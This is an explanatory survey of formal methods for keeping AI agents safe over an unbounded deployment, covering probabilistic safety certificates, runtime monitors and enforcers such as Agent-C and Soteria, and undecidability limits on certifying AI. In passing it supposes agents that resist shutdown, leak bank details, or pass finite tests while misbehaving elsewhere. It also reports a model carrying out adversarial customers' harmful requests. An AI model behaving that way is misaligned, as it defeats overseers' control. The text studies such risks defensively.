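In *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, Clark and Fan (2023) found that a 2021 paper's theorem, which was supposed to guarantee safety with probability 1, was false, and gave a toy counterexample. They derived a modified condition that does guarantee this. They also discuss the role of unbounded controls in such results, which matters in practice because every real motor has a maximum force.

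Wu and colleagues prove that the all-or-nothing pattern is general. Their theorem assumes, as before, that the rule is known and continuous, and that the disturbances are independent, follow one fixed distribution, and have some chance of landing in every part of a bounded range. The safe region and the range of disturbances must also be compact, meaning that each is bounded and includes its edge.

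Under these assumptions, a system has a positive chance of staying safe for ever from some starting state if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set. The "if" part holds because a system that starts inside such a set stays safe for ever.

1. Let V(x) be the chance of staying safe for ever from state x, and suppose it is positive somewhere. Compactness and continuity ensure that V reaches a maximum, m, at some state.
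2. The value of V at that state is the average of V over the possible next states, with unsafe states counting as 0. No next state has a value above m, so the average can equal m only if the next state also has the value m, with probability 1.
3. The states with V = m therefore form a set that the system leaves with probability 0.
4. Suppose that some permitted disturbance did lead out of this set. By continuity, all sufficiently similar disturbances would lead out too. Together they have a positive chance, which contradicts step 3. So no permitted disturbance leads out, and the set is robustly invariant.

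It follows that m is 1. Under these assumptions, the safest state in a region cannot have, say, a 60% chance of lasting forever. Other states can have intermediate chances, because they may or may not make it to safety. In the example with the factors 1.5 and 0.3, the robust invariant set is the single point x = 0. The machine never reaches this point, but surviving runs get ever closer to it.

A small modelling error can change the probability of staying safe for ever from 0 to 1. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes*, show that a bound on a model's error over one step does not in general extend to an infinite horizon. Suppose a model has a set that the system never leaves, but the real system has a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving it at each step. The model's predictions for the next thousand steps are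 almost perfect, but its probability of staying in the set for ever is 1, when the true probability is 0.

### Certifying permanent safety from a sample

Wu and colleagues turn their theorem into a practical method. They first compute a robust invariant set S inside the safe region, using the system's rule and the range of the disturbances but not their probabilities. They then use a sample of disturbances to show that the system is likely to reach S safely from a larger set of starting states, after which there is no further risk.

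For the journey to S, they look for a function h that is zero or negative outside the safe region and grows by at least a factor γ > 1 at each step. If h starts at β or more and cannot exceed H anywhere in the safe region outside S, the system can only keep this up for a limited time before it has to enter S. The maximum number of steps is

K = ⌊log(H/β) / log γ⌋ + 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A computer fits h so that it grows as required under each of M sampled disturbances. With m adjustable coefficients in h, it is enough to have

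M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

Then, with confidence 1 − δ, the growth condition holds at each step with probability at least 1 − ε, and the chance of staying safe forever is at least (1 − ε)^K. K counts only the steps needed to reach S, so the guarantee does not weaken as the deployment continues.

In the first example, the safe region is a disc of radius 1, and the disturbances get stronger further from the centre. The largest robust invariant set covers 10% of the disc, and a worst-case method could not certify any state outside it. With 1,528 sampled disturbances, ε = 0.03 and a confidence of 99.9%, the new method certified about 87% of the disc in three minutes. The guarantee falls from 97% for states that need at most one step to reach S to 86% for five steps and 63% for fifteen. From one state, the certified chance of staying safe for ever was 94.09%, while the bound from an earlier finite-time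 method fell towards zero beyond 100 steps.

The true chance from that state must be far higher than 94%, because a disturbance strong enough to push the system outwards from there would be more than eleven standard deviations from the average. The certified figure is low because a sample of 1,528 is too small to rule out rare events. Reducing ε to 0.0001 would take more than 450,000 samples, each of which adds a constraint to the computation.

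Wu and colleagues tried the method on nine systems described by polynomials, with up to six state variables. In every case, the region it certified at a probability of at least 80% was larger than the region the worst-case methods certified. For the six-variable system, though, the method's region covered only 19% of the safe set.

### What this would require of an AI system

A system can stay safe permanently in two ways. It can stay inside a protected set where the hazard is exactly zero, or its hazard can fall fast enough that the sum over all steps is finite.

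The guard keeps the budget inside a protected set. To do the same for another requirement, the company needs a component that can refuse dangerous actions, and a reliable rule for how that component behaves under every possible input, including hostile ones. The language model usually can't provide this. A model that samples from its full probability distribution could produce any sequence of words, so it resembles the machine with Gaussian noise. If the chance of writing an email with bank details always stays above some fixed level greater than zero, the agent will eventually write one. If the filter's miss rate also stays above such a level, one will eventually be sent. A program with no access to bank details would remove this risk.

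The hazards have a finite sum only if the system keeps improving for as long as it runs. A learning agent might manage this, as might a self-modification gate whose error rate shrinks with each change. But the improvement has to outpace any growth in use. If the hazard per action halves every year while the number of actions doubles, the yearly risk stays the same and the system is certain to fail eventually. A constant background risk, such as from hardware faults, also makes eventual failure certain, however good the software becomes.

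If the background risk is low enough, the company may not care. An agent that takes a million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure, has about a 1% chance of failing within 27 years. The agent would certainly fail if it ran forever, but the company would probably replace it long before it failed.

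## What can a runtime monitor detect and prevent?

The methods described so far are used before deployment to work out what a system can do or how likely it is to fail. This is often impossible for an agent built on a language model, but a company can still check each action as it happens. A *runtime monitor* is a program that watches a running system and reports whether the system has met or broken a requirement. An *enforcer* can also block, change or insert actions. The guard is an enforcer because it can block payments.

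### Three verdicts

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, gives a monitor three possible verdicts after each step. They depend on how the log so far could continue:

- *Violated:* every possible continuation breaks the requirement.
- *Satisfied:* every possible continuation meets it.
- *Undecided:* some continuations meet it and others break it.

The first two verdicts are final, because further events can only narrow down the possible continuations.

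Suppose the company has no guard, only a monitor that adds up the payments. The agent pays 400, then 300, then 350. The verdict is "undecided" at 400 and at 700, and "violated" at 1,050. If the agent had paid nothing for ten years after reaching 700, the verdict would still be "undecided", because the next payment could be 350. A monitor of this safety property can therefore report a violation but never confirm success. If the property is instead "the agent eventually places its first order", the monitor can confirm success but never report a violation.

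A monitor can confirm that something will never happen if its model of the system rules that out. For example, if the company permanently closes the agent's bank account after the agent has spent 700, the agent can no longer exceed its budget. This verdict is only as reliable as the model. A monitor whose model included the guard's rule could report "satisfied" before the first payment, but only because the invariant proof had already shown that the agent would never exceed its budget.

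### Requirements that no monitor can settle

A runtime monitor's verdict on the requirement "the agent backs up its records infinitely often" stays "undecided" forever, because any finite log could continue with a backup every night, which would meet the requirement, or with no more backups, which would break it.

A requirement is *monitorable* if, after every finite log, some finite continuation would produce a final verdict. A requirement that something happen infinitely often fails this test from the first step, as does a requirement that it happen only finitely often. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof, which also applies to "the agent needs a restart only finitely many times". If a monitor ever reported success, the agent could still need a restart every day from then on. If it ever reported a violation, the agent could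 run without restarts from then on and meet the requirement, because the log so far contains only finitely many. Either verdict could turn out to be wrong, so a monitor that makes no mistakes can never give one.

Some requirements can become impossible for a monitor to settle once a run is under way. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, gives a formula meaning "the agent logs in first and then makes backups infinitely often". If the agent does anything else first, the monitor reports a violation. If the agent logs in, the monitor will never report anything. Bauer checks for this problem by building the monitor as a finite-state machine and looking for an undecided state from which no path leads to a verdict.

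A monitor can miss some violations of a requirement even when the requirement is monitorable. Aceto and colleagues discuss the requirement "failure never occurs, and success is eventually reached". It is monitorable because a failure could still occur at any point, which would give a definite verdict. But a run with neither a failure nor a success violates the requirement while the verdict stays "undecided" forever. A monitor can catch every violation only if the requirement is a safety property.

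### Faults that the log does not show

So far we have assumed that the monitor sees every event, but real logs leave a lot out. Bollig calls a fault *diagnosable* if an observer who sees only the log, and knows how the system can behave, always finds out eventually that the fault has occurred.

In four small example systems, the log records p for each normal step and r for each step in recovery mode, but does not record the error itself. Each system can also run forever without an error, and then the log contains only p.

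| System | What the log shows if an error occurs | When the observer knows |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | p at the error, one more p, then r for ever | Two steps after the error |
| S2 | p at the error, then p for ever | Never |
| S3 | A blank entry at the error, then p for ever | Immediately |
| S4 | p at the error, any finite number of further p's, then r for ever | Eventually, with no limit on the delay |

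If S4 has logged p six times, an error may have occurred at any of the six steps, or not at all. If the seventh entry is r, the observer knows that an error has occurred, because r appears only in faulty runs. Every faulty run eventually reaches r, so the observer will learn of every error.

In S4, however, no fixed waiting time is long enough to rule out an earlier error. For any number D, S4 has a run with an error at step 1 followed by D more p's, and its log up to that point is identical to that of a faultless run. Ten years of p's therefore cannot rule out an error on the first day. In S1, by contrast, a p at step n rules out any error at step n − 2 or earlier.

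An agent that copies a customer list into its private notes and may use it some day resembles S4. One that passes the list on through an unlogged channel resembles S2. Better analysis of the log won't help in that case, so the company has to record more or close the channel.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting

The simplest enforcer watches a program and shuts it down just before it breaks a rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The argument rests on what the monitor can know:

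- It sees one run, so it cannot enforce a requirement that compares different runs.
- It cannot see the future, and the program might stop at any moment. It therefore cannot let a forbidden sequence through in the hope that later steps will put things right.
- If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

A requirement that fits all three limits is a safety property.

For other requirements, a company can sometimes enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property. For example, it can stop the agent that writes its messages from ever reading the highest price the company would pay. No monitor of this kind can enforce the exact requirement, that the messages never give away that price, because doing so requires comparing runs. The stricter rule also forbids many harmless runs, such as those in which the agent reads the price and reveals nothing.

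Schneider also showed that monitors can be combined. If one enforces the budget and another enforces the list of approved suppliers, running them together enforces both rules.

The theorem sets an upper limit on what a monitor can enforce, and some safety properties within that limit still cannot be enforced. The monitor needs enough memory, enough control to stop the program, and protection from the program's interference. Schneider did not expect memory to be a problem in practice, but it can be in a deployment with no end date. To enforce the budget, the guard stores a single number, however long it runs. To prevent the agent from paying the same invoice twice, it needs a record of paid invoices, which may grow for as long as the agent runs.

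### Holding actions back

The requirement "every payment is eventually followed by an entry in the accounts" is not a safety property, because the entry can always come later. A monitor that can only halt the agent has no good choice when the agent asks to pay. If it allows the payment, the entry may never come, but if it halts the agent, it may stop one that would have made the entry.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied *edit automata*, which can suppress actions and insert them. Such a monitor could enforce the requirement as follows:

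1. The agent asks to pay. The monitor holds the payment back but tells the agent that it went through.
2. The agent makes the entry in the accounts.
3. The monitor releases the payment and then the entry.

If the entry never comes, the payment is never made. A run that would have met the requirement anyway keeps the same actions in the same order, but with a delay.

This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*, which include every safety property and some liveness properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do, so during a valid run the monitor keeps reaching points where it can release everything it has held back.

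Overlapping duties can keep a monitor from ever reaching a point at which it can safely release what it holds. Suppose each order needs its own receipt, and the agent always places the next order before filing the receipt for the last one. Every order eventually gets its receipt, but at least one receipt is always outstanding.

The method also works only if the agent can carry on as if the action had happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. Payments have the same problem if the agent records the payment in the accounts only when the goods arrive, because the supplier won't ship until it is paid.

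*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this to AI agents that use tools. If a gate must decide on each irreversible action before it happens, and must never interfere with a run that follows the rules, it can enforce only safety properties. This holds even if the gate can replace an action with a different one. The limit for an agent that spends money and sends messages is therefore much the same as Schneider's.

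### Events that no enforcer can prevent

Adding a 24-hour deadline to "the agent places every valid order" turns it into a safety property, so a monitor can detect every late order. But detecting a late order doesn't prevent it, because the rule is broken when the 24 hours run out, and no program can stop time from passing.

Schneider noticed this problem, and Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built it into the theory. They divide events into *controllable* ones, which the enforcer can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which it can see but not prevent. Two rules illustrate the difference:

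- *After a failed login, nobody may log in for three time units.* This is enforceable. The enforcer cannot prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can refuse the next login.
- *Every request must receive a delivery within three time units.* This is not enforceable by shutting the system down. Three ticks of the clock after the request, the rule still holds. The fourth tick breaks it, and the enforcer has no way to block a tick.

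In general, a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation results from an event the monitor can control. Basin and colleagues also show that a program can decide whether a rule that a finite-state machine can express is enforceable, though this may require a lot of computation.

An enforcer that can take actions of its own can meet some deadlines. For example, the guard can cancel a reservation after 30 days because it can perform the cancellation itself. To meet the 24-hour deadline, it would also have to choose a supplier and place the order, which is the agent's job.

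### A safe action must always exist

Engineers who put learned controllers into machines often add a *shield*, a program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to danger. The *Simplex architecture* switches between two controllers. An advanced, unverified controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, verified one takes over before the machine leaves the region in which the verified controller can keep it safe.

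All these designs, including the guard, depend on one condition. In every state that the enforcer permits, there must be at least one action that leads only to permitted states, whatever the environment does. For a system with finitely many states, a computer can find the largest set of states that meets this condition:

1. Start with all the states that don't themselves break the requirement.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead out of the set.
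3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

If the starting state is among those removed, no enforcer can guarantee the requirement.

With the guard, step 2 removes nothing, because in any state within the budget the guard can refuse the next payment and leave the total unchanged. Ray proves more generally that blocking an action never breaks a safety rule that concerns only an agent's effects on the outside world.

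An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Suppose one is flying at 100 metres per second straight towards the edge of its permitted zone, and its tightest turn has a radius of 1,000 metres. While turning, it gets up to 1,000 metres closer to the edge. The monitor checks its position once a second.

At 1,050 metres from the edge of the zone, the aircraft has broken no rule. But if it flies straight for another second, it will be 950 metres from the edge, and even its tightest turn will take it 50 metres outside. The monitor must therefore order the turn as soon as a check finds the aircraft less than 1,100 metres from the edge.

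The aircraft can then circle inside the zone, but only until it runs out of fuel. The permitted states must therefore also leave the aircraft enough fuel to reach a runway, where it can stop.

Some purchasing rules are more like the aircraft example than the payment example. Suppose a hospital's agent must always keep ten days' supply of a drug in stock. Patients use the drug every day, so if the monitor refused every order, the hospital would eventually break the rule. If deliveries take three days and use is steady, the agent has to reorder while at least 13 days' supply remains. Even then, the guarantee depends on the supplier delivering on time.

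### Enforcing rules on language-model agents

Researchers have recently built enforcers for the rules that businesses give to AI agents, such as "confirm the customer's identity before opening an order".

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which lets developers write rules about which tool calls must come before or after others. Each time the agent proposes a call, a solver checks whether any continuation of the log could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C makes the model generate a different call.

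A monitor that uses a solver to check whether the rules can still be satisfied can block a call that would make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose one rule requires an emailed receipt after every payment, and another forbids emails to customers who have opted out. Taking a payment from a customer who has opted out breaks neither rule at that moment, but no later action can satisfy both, so the solver rejects the call. The check shows only that some sequence of later actions would satisfy the rules, not that the email server will work when the agent needs it.

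*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds a planning step to runtime monitoring. The agent first writes a flowchart of the tool calls it intends to make. Before the agent calls any tool, a program verifier checks that every path follows the rules and that the agent cannot get stuck. For example, the verifier rejects a plan that would cancel a flight booking without checking whether the passenger has already flown. The agent has up to eight further attempts to correct a plan. During the task, a monitor checks each call against the log, and when it blocks one, the agent can consult the plan for another way forward.

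The two teams used different versions of the same simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. He and colleagues also used Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks involving files and documents. In this table, a task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

| System, model and tasks | Tasks without a violation, unguarded → guarded | Successful tasks, unguarded → guarded |
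|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% → 100% | 42% → 44% |
| Agent-C, GPT-5, airline | 71% → 100% | 38% → 43% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6, shop | 88% → 100% | 46% → 90% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 82% → 100% | 52% → 88% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 56% → 100% | 12% → 19% |

Kamath and colleagues also wrote tasks in which the customer tries to make the agent break the rules. In the shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of these tasks when unguarded and in none of them with Agent-C.

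The 100% figures are less impressive than they look, because He and colleagues count violations of the same formulas that their monitor enforces, so a working monitor should score 100%. The score would not reflect mistakes in translating the written policy into formulas. While auditing their results, the team corrected some rules they had encoded wrongly and added others that were missing.

The success rates are more informative, because they also depend on whether the agent did what the customer needed. Blocking forbidden calls can raise these rates. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that a forbidden call may silently corrupt the data and make the task impossible to complete. Planning probably also contributed a lot to Soteria's larger gains. But in a test on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, the agent still committed 12 violations with verified plans but no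 monitor, compared with 13 with unverified plans. Adding the monitor reduced the number to zero.

The overhead varies widely. Agent-C averaged 480 seconds per task with the open model Qwen3-32B, 44% longer than the unguarded agent. Soteria raised the cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80, because it makes a new plan after each message from the customer. On Toolathlon, where one plan per task is enough, Soteria cut the cost from $0.97 to $0.43. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a lighter design that checks each action against rules written in Datalog, a database query language. A typical check took less than a millisecond, and average running time changed by less than 7%.

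All of these experiments were much shorter than a real deployment. This matters little for rules that require one action before another, because the monitor checks each call the same way no matter how many came before it. Rules that require a later action depend on the task ending. Soteria can require an agent to read a file back after writing it because the monitor can check for unfinished duties at the end of each task. Agent-C's proof likewise covers runs that end normally. An agent that works continuously has no such endpoint, so the company would have to divide its work into tasks that finish.

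These guarantees also require rules that a program can check exactly. Ray contrasts a daily limit on transfers, which a counter can enforce, with a ban on emailing personal information to strangers, which needs a judge, usually another model, to decide what counts as personal information. The judge will sometimes be wrong, and as with the filter for bank details, the misses add up over a long deployment. Making the judge stricter lets fewer forbidden emails through but blocks more harmless ones. Ray shows that, for a fixed stream of emails, the information available to the judge limits how good this trade-off can be, and combining judges that use the same information cannot improve on that limit.

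## Can one procedure certify any AI system for all future time?

The guard's proof covers one small program, and someone had to find the invariant first. A universal checker would save that work: given the code of any AI system and a forbidden action, it would always answer correctly whether the system will ever take that action. Computability theory, which studies what programs can and can't work out, shows that nobody can build one. Its theorems leave open whether someone could permanently certify a particular capable AI system, though some researchers conclude that nobody can.

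### The halting problem

The *halting problem* is to work out whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case.

Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. Anyone could then write a program D that reads the text of a program p and does two things:

1. It uses H to find out whether p would halt if p received its own text as input.
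2. If the answer is yes, D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H answers that it will halt, and halts if H answers that it will loop. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no question *undecidable* if no program can answer it correctly in every case.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same trick against a checker for AI systems. It describes a model that contains a copy of the checker, runs it on the model's own code, and misbehaves exactly when the verdict is "aligned".

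### From halting to safety

A system can defeat the checker without containing a copy of it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give a short proof that would turn any universal safety checker into a solution to the halting problem. To apply it to the purchasing agent, take any program P with any input, and build an agent that does the following:

- It buys supplies as usual.
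- At each step, it also carries out one instruction of P in the background.
- If P ever finishes, it emails the customers' bank details to a supplier.

This agent leaks the details if and only if P halts. A checker that was always right about such agents would solve the halting problem, so there is no such checker.

Each of the agent's steps finishes promptly even if P runs forever, so the difficulty isn't that the agent might freeze. Li and colleagues prove that if a class of systems includes one of these agents for every program, no algorithm can decide for every system in the class whether it will keep to a fixed goal forever. Combining several checkers doesn't help, because a single program could run them all.

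Even a very short P can make the agent hard to judge. Suppose P searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number. Certifying this agent would require proving Goldbach's conjecture.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the result. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on what a program computes, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. The original version also covers only how a program's final output depends on its inputs, whereas an agent acts while it runs, for example by sending emails and making payments. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends a related theorem to behaviour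 of this kind.

### What a simulation can settle

A simulation of the agent would eventually reveal any leak but, like a runtime monitor, could never confirm that the agent is permanently safe.

Logicians call a claim Σ₁ if a finite search can confirm it whenever it is true, and Π₁ if a finite search can refute it whenever it is false. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) classifies "this program is safe" as Π₁ and "this program has a safety proof" as Σ₁. A computer can find a safety proof, if one exists, by checking all possible proofs in order of length.

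Engineers could run two searches side by side, one for a violation and one for a proof of safety. If every safe program had a proof, one of the searches would always succeed, and together they would form a universal checker. No such checker can exist, so under any sound proof method, some safe programs have no proof. There must be infinitely many of these programs, because engineers could add a finite list to the checker by hand. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a similar limit by comparing the information in a system with the information in the proof method, and points out that more computing power doesn't remove it.

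If the time horizon is fixed, it is possible in principle to check whether a system will fail within it. For a deterministic system in a known environment, simulating a million steps shows whether it will fail within a million steps. If the system receives unpredictable input, the checker has to try every possible input sequence, which may be infeasible in practice. With only two possible inputs at each step, there are about 10³⁰ sequences of 100 steps.

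Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies both results to *corrigibility*, roughly meaning that an agent lets people correct it and switch it off. He proves by the same kind of reduction that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent could ever violate corrigibility. He then describes a "decidable island" where the question extends only to a chosen horizon, and a randomised procedure is supposed to settle it in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

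The first result is solid, but the proof of the second doesn't establish what Nayebi claims. He defines an agent as safe if its chance of a violation within the horizon is zero. The procedure in his proof simulates the agent many times and accepts it if the estimated share of runs with a violation is below a quarter. An agent that resists shutdown in 10% of runs would usually pass. An exhaustive check would be exact, but the computation it requires can grow exponentially with the horizon. Sampling requires less computation but can miss rare failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a violation that occurs in one run in a million, an engineer would need about three million runs.

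### What the theorems leave possible

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) draws a much broader conclusion, that it is impossible in principle to contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. Containment here means stopping the agent from acting when it would harm people and letting it act otherwise. The conclusion rests on a proof, by reduction from the halting problem, that no program can do this in every case.

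The definition requires the containment program to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one, so the theorem does not cover a program that may also block some harmless runs. The proof also assumes that the superintelligence can run an instruction that directly harms people. If every dangerous instruction first has to pass a program like the guard, the reduction fails. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about controlling AI, notes that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs.

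Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, but argue that it can't help with a superintelligence, because such a system must be able to run any program and take the state of the world as input. Their argument is a reason to doubt that anyone can prove everything we would want about such a system, but it doesn't undermine the budget proof, which holds whatever the agent does.

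The guard can prevent every overspend, even though nobody can determine in general whether an agent will ever try to overspend. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* cites work by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider that helps to explain why. A check before a program runs can enforce only decidable requirements. A monitor that acts during the run can also enforce some undecidable ones, but only if a finite search can find any violation.

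Undecidability also doesn't prevent engineers from proving individual programs safe. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* calls the opposite view a misreading and points to verified software. Engineers have proved the correctness of a complete operating-system kernel, seL4, and of a C compiler, CompCert. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves mention about 40 tiny programs that researchers believed, but had not proved, would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases with a machine-checked proof, although the general halting problem remains undecidable.

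A checker can also be sound but incomplete, meaning that it never approves an unsafe program but rejects some safe ones. Programmers use such checkers every day. For example, a type checker may reject a program that adds a number to a piece of text, even if the faulty line could never run. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes this as trading flexibility for reliability, because programmers have to write in a restricted style that the checker can analyse.

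For the budget, the company could use a very simple sound checker. It approves a payment system if every payment passes through an exact copy of the guard and rejects everything else. The checker would reject infinitely many systems that never overspend, but this matters little because the company chooses what to build. The theorems apply to a checker that must handle any program it is given, but engineers can start with a design they know how to prove safe.

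*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* therefore recommends designing a system so that its safety proof exists before deployment, instead of looking for a proof after building it. Melo and colleagues similarly propose starting from a few components proven safe and combining them only in ways that preserve safety. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them are safe. Nayebi doubts that people will accept such restrictions. He may be right, since unrestricted models are useful and nobody knows how to build a general language model out of proven parts. But computability theory has no bearing on what developers will accept.

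### Machines that must halt

Melo and colleagues also propose that every AI system be guaranteed to halt. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each answer, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, a computer can in principle try all 2^L inputs and check each answer. It takes less computation to filter the answers, replacing any bad one with a harmless default.

Agents don't fit this pattern, because they call the network in a loop that may never end. A filter that examines only the agent's final output would never check an agent that doesn't finish. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. Alternatively, they suggest a utility function with a penalty that grows over time until stopping is always the better choice. The counter is much safer, because the penalty works only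 if the agent maximises that function, which is part of what the company wants to verify.

Requiring a system to halt makes its alignment decidable, but it doesn't make the system aligned, and the check may still take far too long. A deployment with no end date adds another problem, because the company will restart the agent whenever it halts. Suppose each day's run can spend at most 60 before it must stop. Every run passes its check, but the total can exceed the limit of 1,000 on the seventeenth day. To prevent this, the total has to carry over from one run to the next, and the proof has to cover the whole sequence of runs. That is an invariant proof like the guard's, which doesn't require anything to halt.

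### Finite machines

Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem for any one of them is decidable. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it is deterministic and receives no input, it must repeat a state within 2ⁿ steps and then loop forever, so if it hasn't failed by then, it never will. If it does receive input, a program can check for failures by listing every state the machine could reach.

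Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that AGI alignment is unverifiable even for finite systems. He defines AGI as a system that can run any program and modify itself without restriction. For infinitely many possible inputs, he relies on Rice's theorem and Gödel's result that every sufficiently strong formal system leaves some truths unproved. For finite systems, he relies on a theorem that Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

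Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns finite structures, such as tables, and first-order sentences, which use "for all" and "there is" to describe the entries. No procedure can list all the sentences that are true of every finite structure. The proof again starts from halting:

1. For any program P, write a sentence that describes the complete log of a run that ends. The first row is P's starting state, each row follows from the one before by P's rules, and in the last row P has halted.
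2. Some finite table fits this description if and only if P halts.
3. So the sentence "no table fits this description" is true of every finite table if and only if P runs forever.
4. A procedure that listed all such truths would eventually confirm that P runs forever, whenever it does. A simulation would reveal the opposite. Together they would solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita uses this to argue against Melo and colleagues. He argues that a computer can check one finite machine, but an AGI may turn itself into a different machine. A certificate would therefore have to cover finite configurations of every size, which he says no algorithm can check in general.

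Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows only that no single procedure can settle every question of this kind, so a proof can still settle a particular one. The guard's proof, for example, still works if we replace 1,000 with any other budget, so one short argument covers infinitely many finite systems. If the hardware also limits how much memory the system can ever use, there are only finitely many configurations to consider.

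For a machine of fixed size, the limit is the amount of computation a check requires. If the two-number guard counts only whole units, it has 501,501 states within the budget, and a computer could visit them all. A machine with just 300 bits of memory can have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Gumbau Mezquita compares this to chess, where a perfect move exists in every position but nobody can search all the positions to find it. He shows that checking some properties of a fixed finite system is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Computer scientists generally believe no efficient method can solve all such problems.

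He concludes that, in the worst case, no checker can be sound, complete and efficient at once, though he notes that some properties are easier to check. For most purposes, it is best to give up completeness, because a company can redesign a safe system that its checker rejects.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

In the second half of his paper, Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He asks whether an algorithm can identify which programs keep their safety status, meaning that the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. He proves that no algorithm can do this under two main conditions: the successor's behaviour depends only on the current program's behaviour, and the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. The proof treats keeping safety status as a property of what a program computes and applies Rice's theorem.

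He concludes that no algorithm can take a program known to be safe and predict whether its successor will be safe. He also concludes that permanent certification is possible only for what he calls narrow systems, whose behaviour has stopped changing.

Neither conclusion follows from the theorem, and his own example contradicts the first. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rule changes the program so that it answers at most one. The example meets all the theorem's conditions, but every safe program has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is never wrong. No algorithm can work out whether the current program in this example is safe, but the first conclusion assumes that we already know this.

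The prediction is undecidable for some other rules. Suppose an update switches on a dormant part of the program. The program may be provably safe before the update, whatever that part contains, but its safety afterward depends on that part, which could be any code.

The second conclusion fails even for a very simple system. Suppose a program only prints its version number, and each update raises that number by one. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet a one-line induction proves that it never makes a payment. The purchasing agent is a more useful example, because the budget proof already covers any change to the agent that leaves the guard in control of every payment. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem may not apply if the system is limited to a fixed set of permitted changes, though he adds that this limit reduces the system's ability to improve.

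His use of "narrow" also makes the conclusion sound stronger than it is. By his definition, a model becomes narrow once its behaviour is fixed, even if it can write software, translate novels and diagnose diseases, though most people would still call such a model general.

He then considers using one AGI to supervise another. He argues that a supervisor must be at least as expressive as the system it checks, so it needs a supervisor of its own, and so on. This regress is a serious problem for a supervisor that must predict everything another system will do. The guard avoids it by controlling the payments instead of predicting the agent.

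Another theorem covers checkers that approve a system if it does well on a finite set of test inputs. For any such checker, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. The system can keep this up through every update, even if the checker adds new tests each time. This is a sound objection to relying on a fixed, known set of tests. It doesn't apply to checkers that use proofs, since a proof can cover infinitely many inputs without running the program on any of them, as the guard's proof does. Gumbau Mezquita nonetheless extends the objection to every checker that finishes in finite time, on the grounds that no algorithm can inspect infinitely many inputs.

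## Can a system that keeps learning stay safe forever?

The guard keeps the company within budget however much the agent learns. Other requirements depend on the agent's own judgement. For example, no small fixed program can recognise every supplier that will turn out to be a fraud. The company might hope that the agent learns from experience and that such mistakes become rare fast enough for its hazards to have a finite sum. Learning theory studies when this is possible, and much depends on whether the agent can ask for help.

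### Risks too rare for any sample

Suppose the agent can pay foreign suppliers through two payment services. One is perfectly reliable. With each payment, the other has a small chance p of permanently locking the company out of its account. The agent doesn't know which is which, and the company requires that a lockout never happens.

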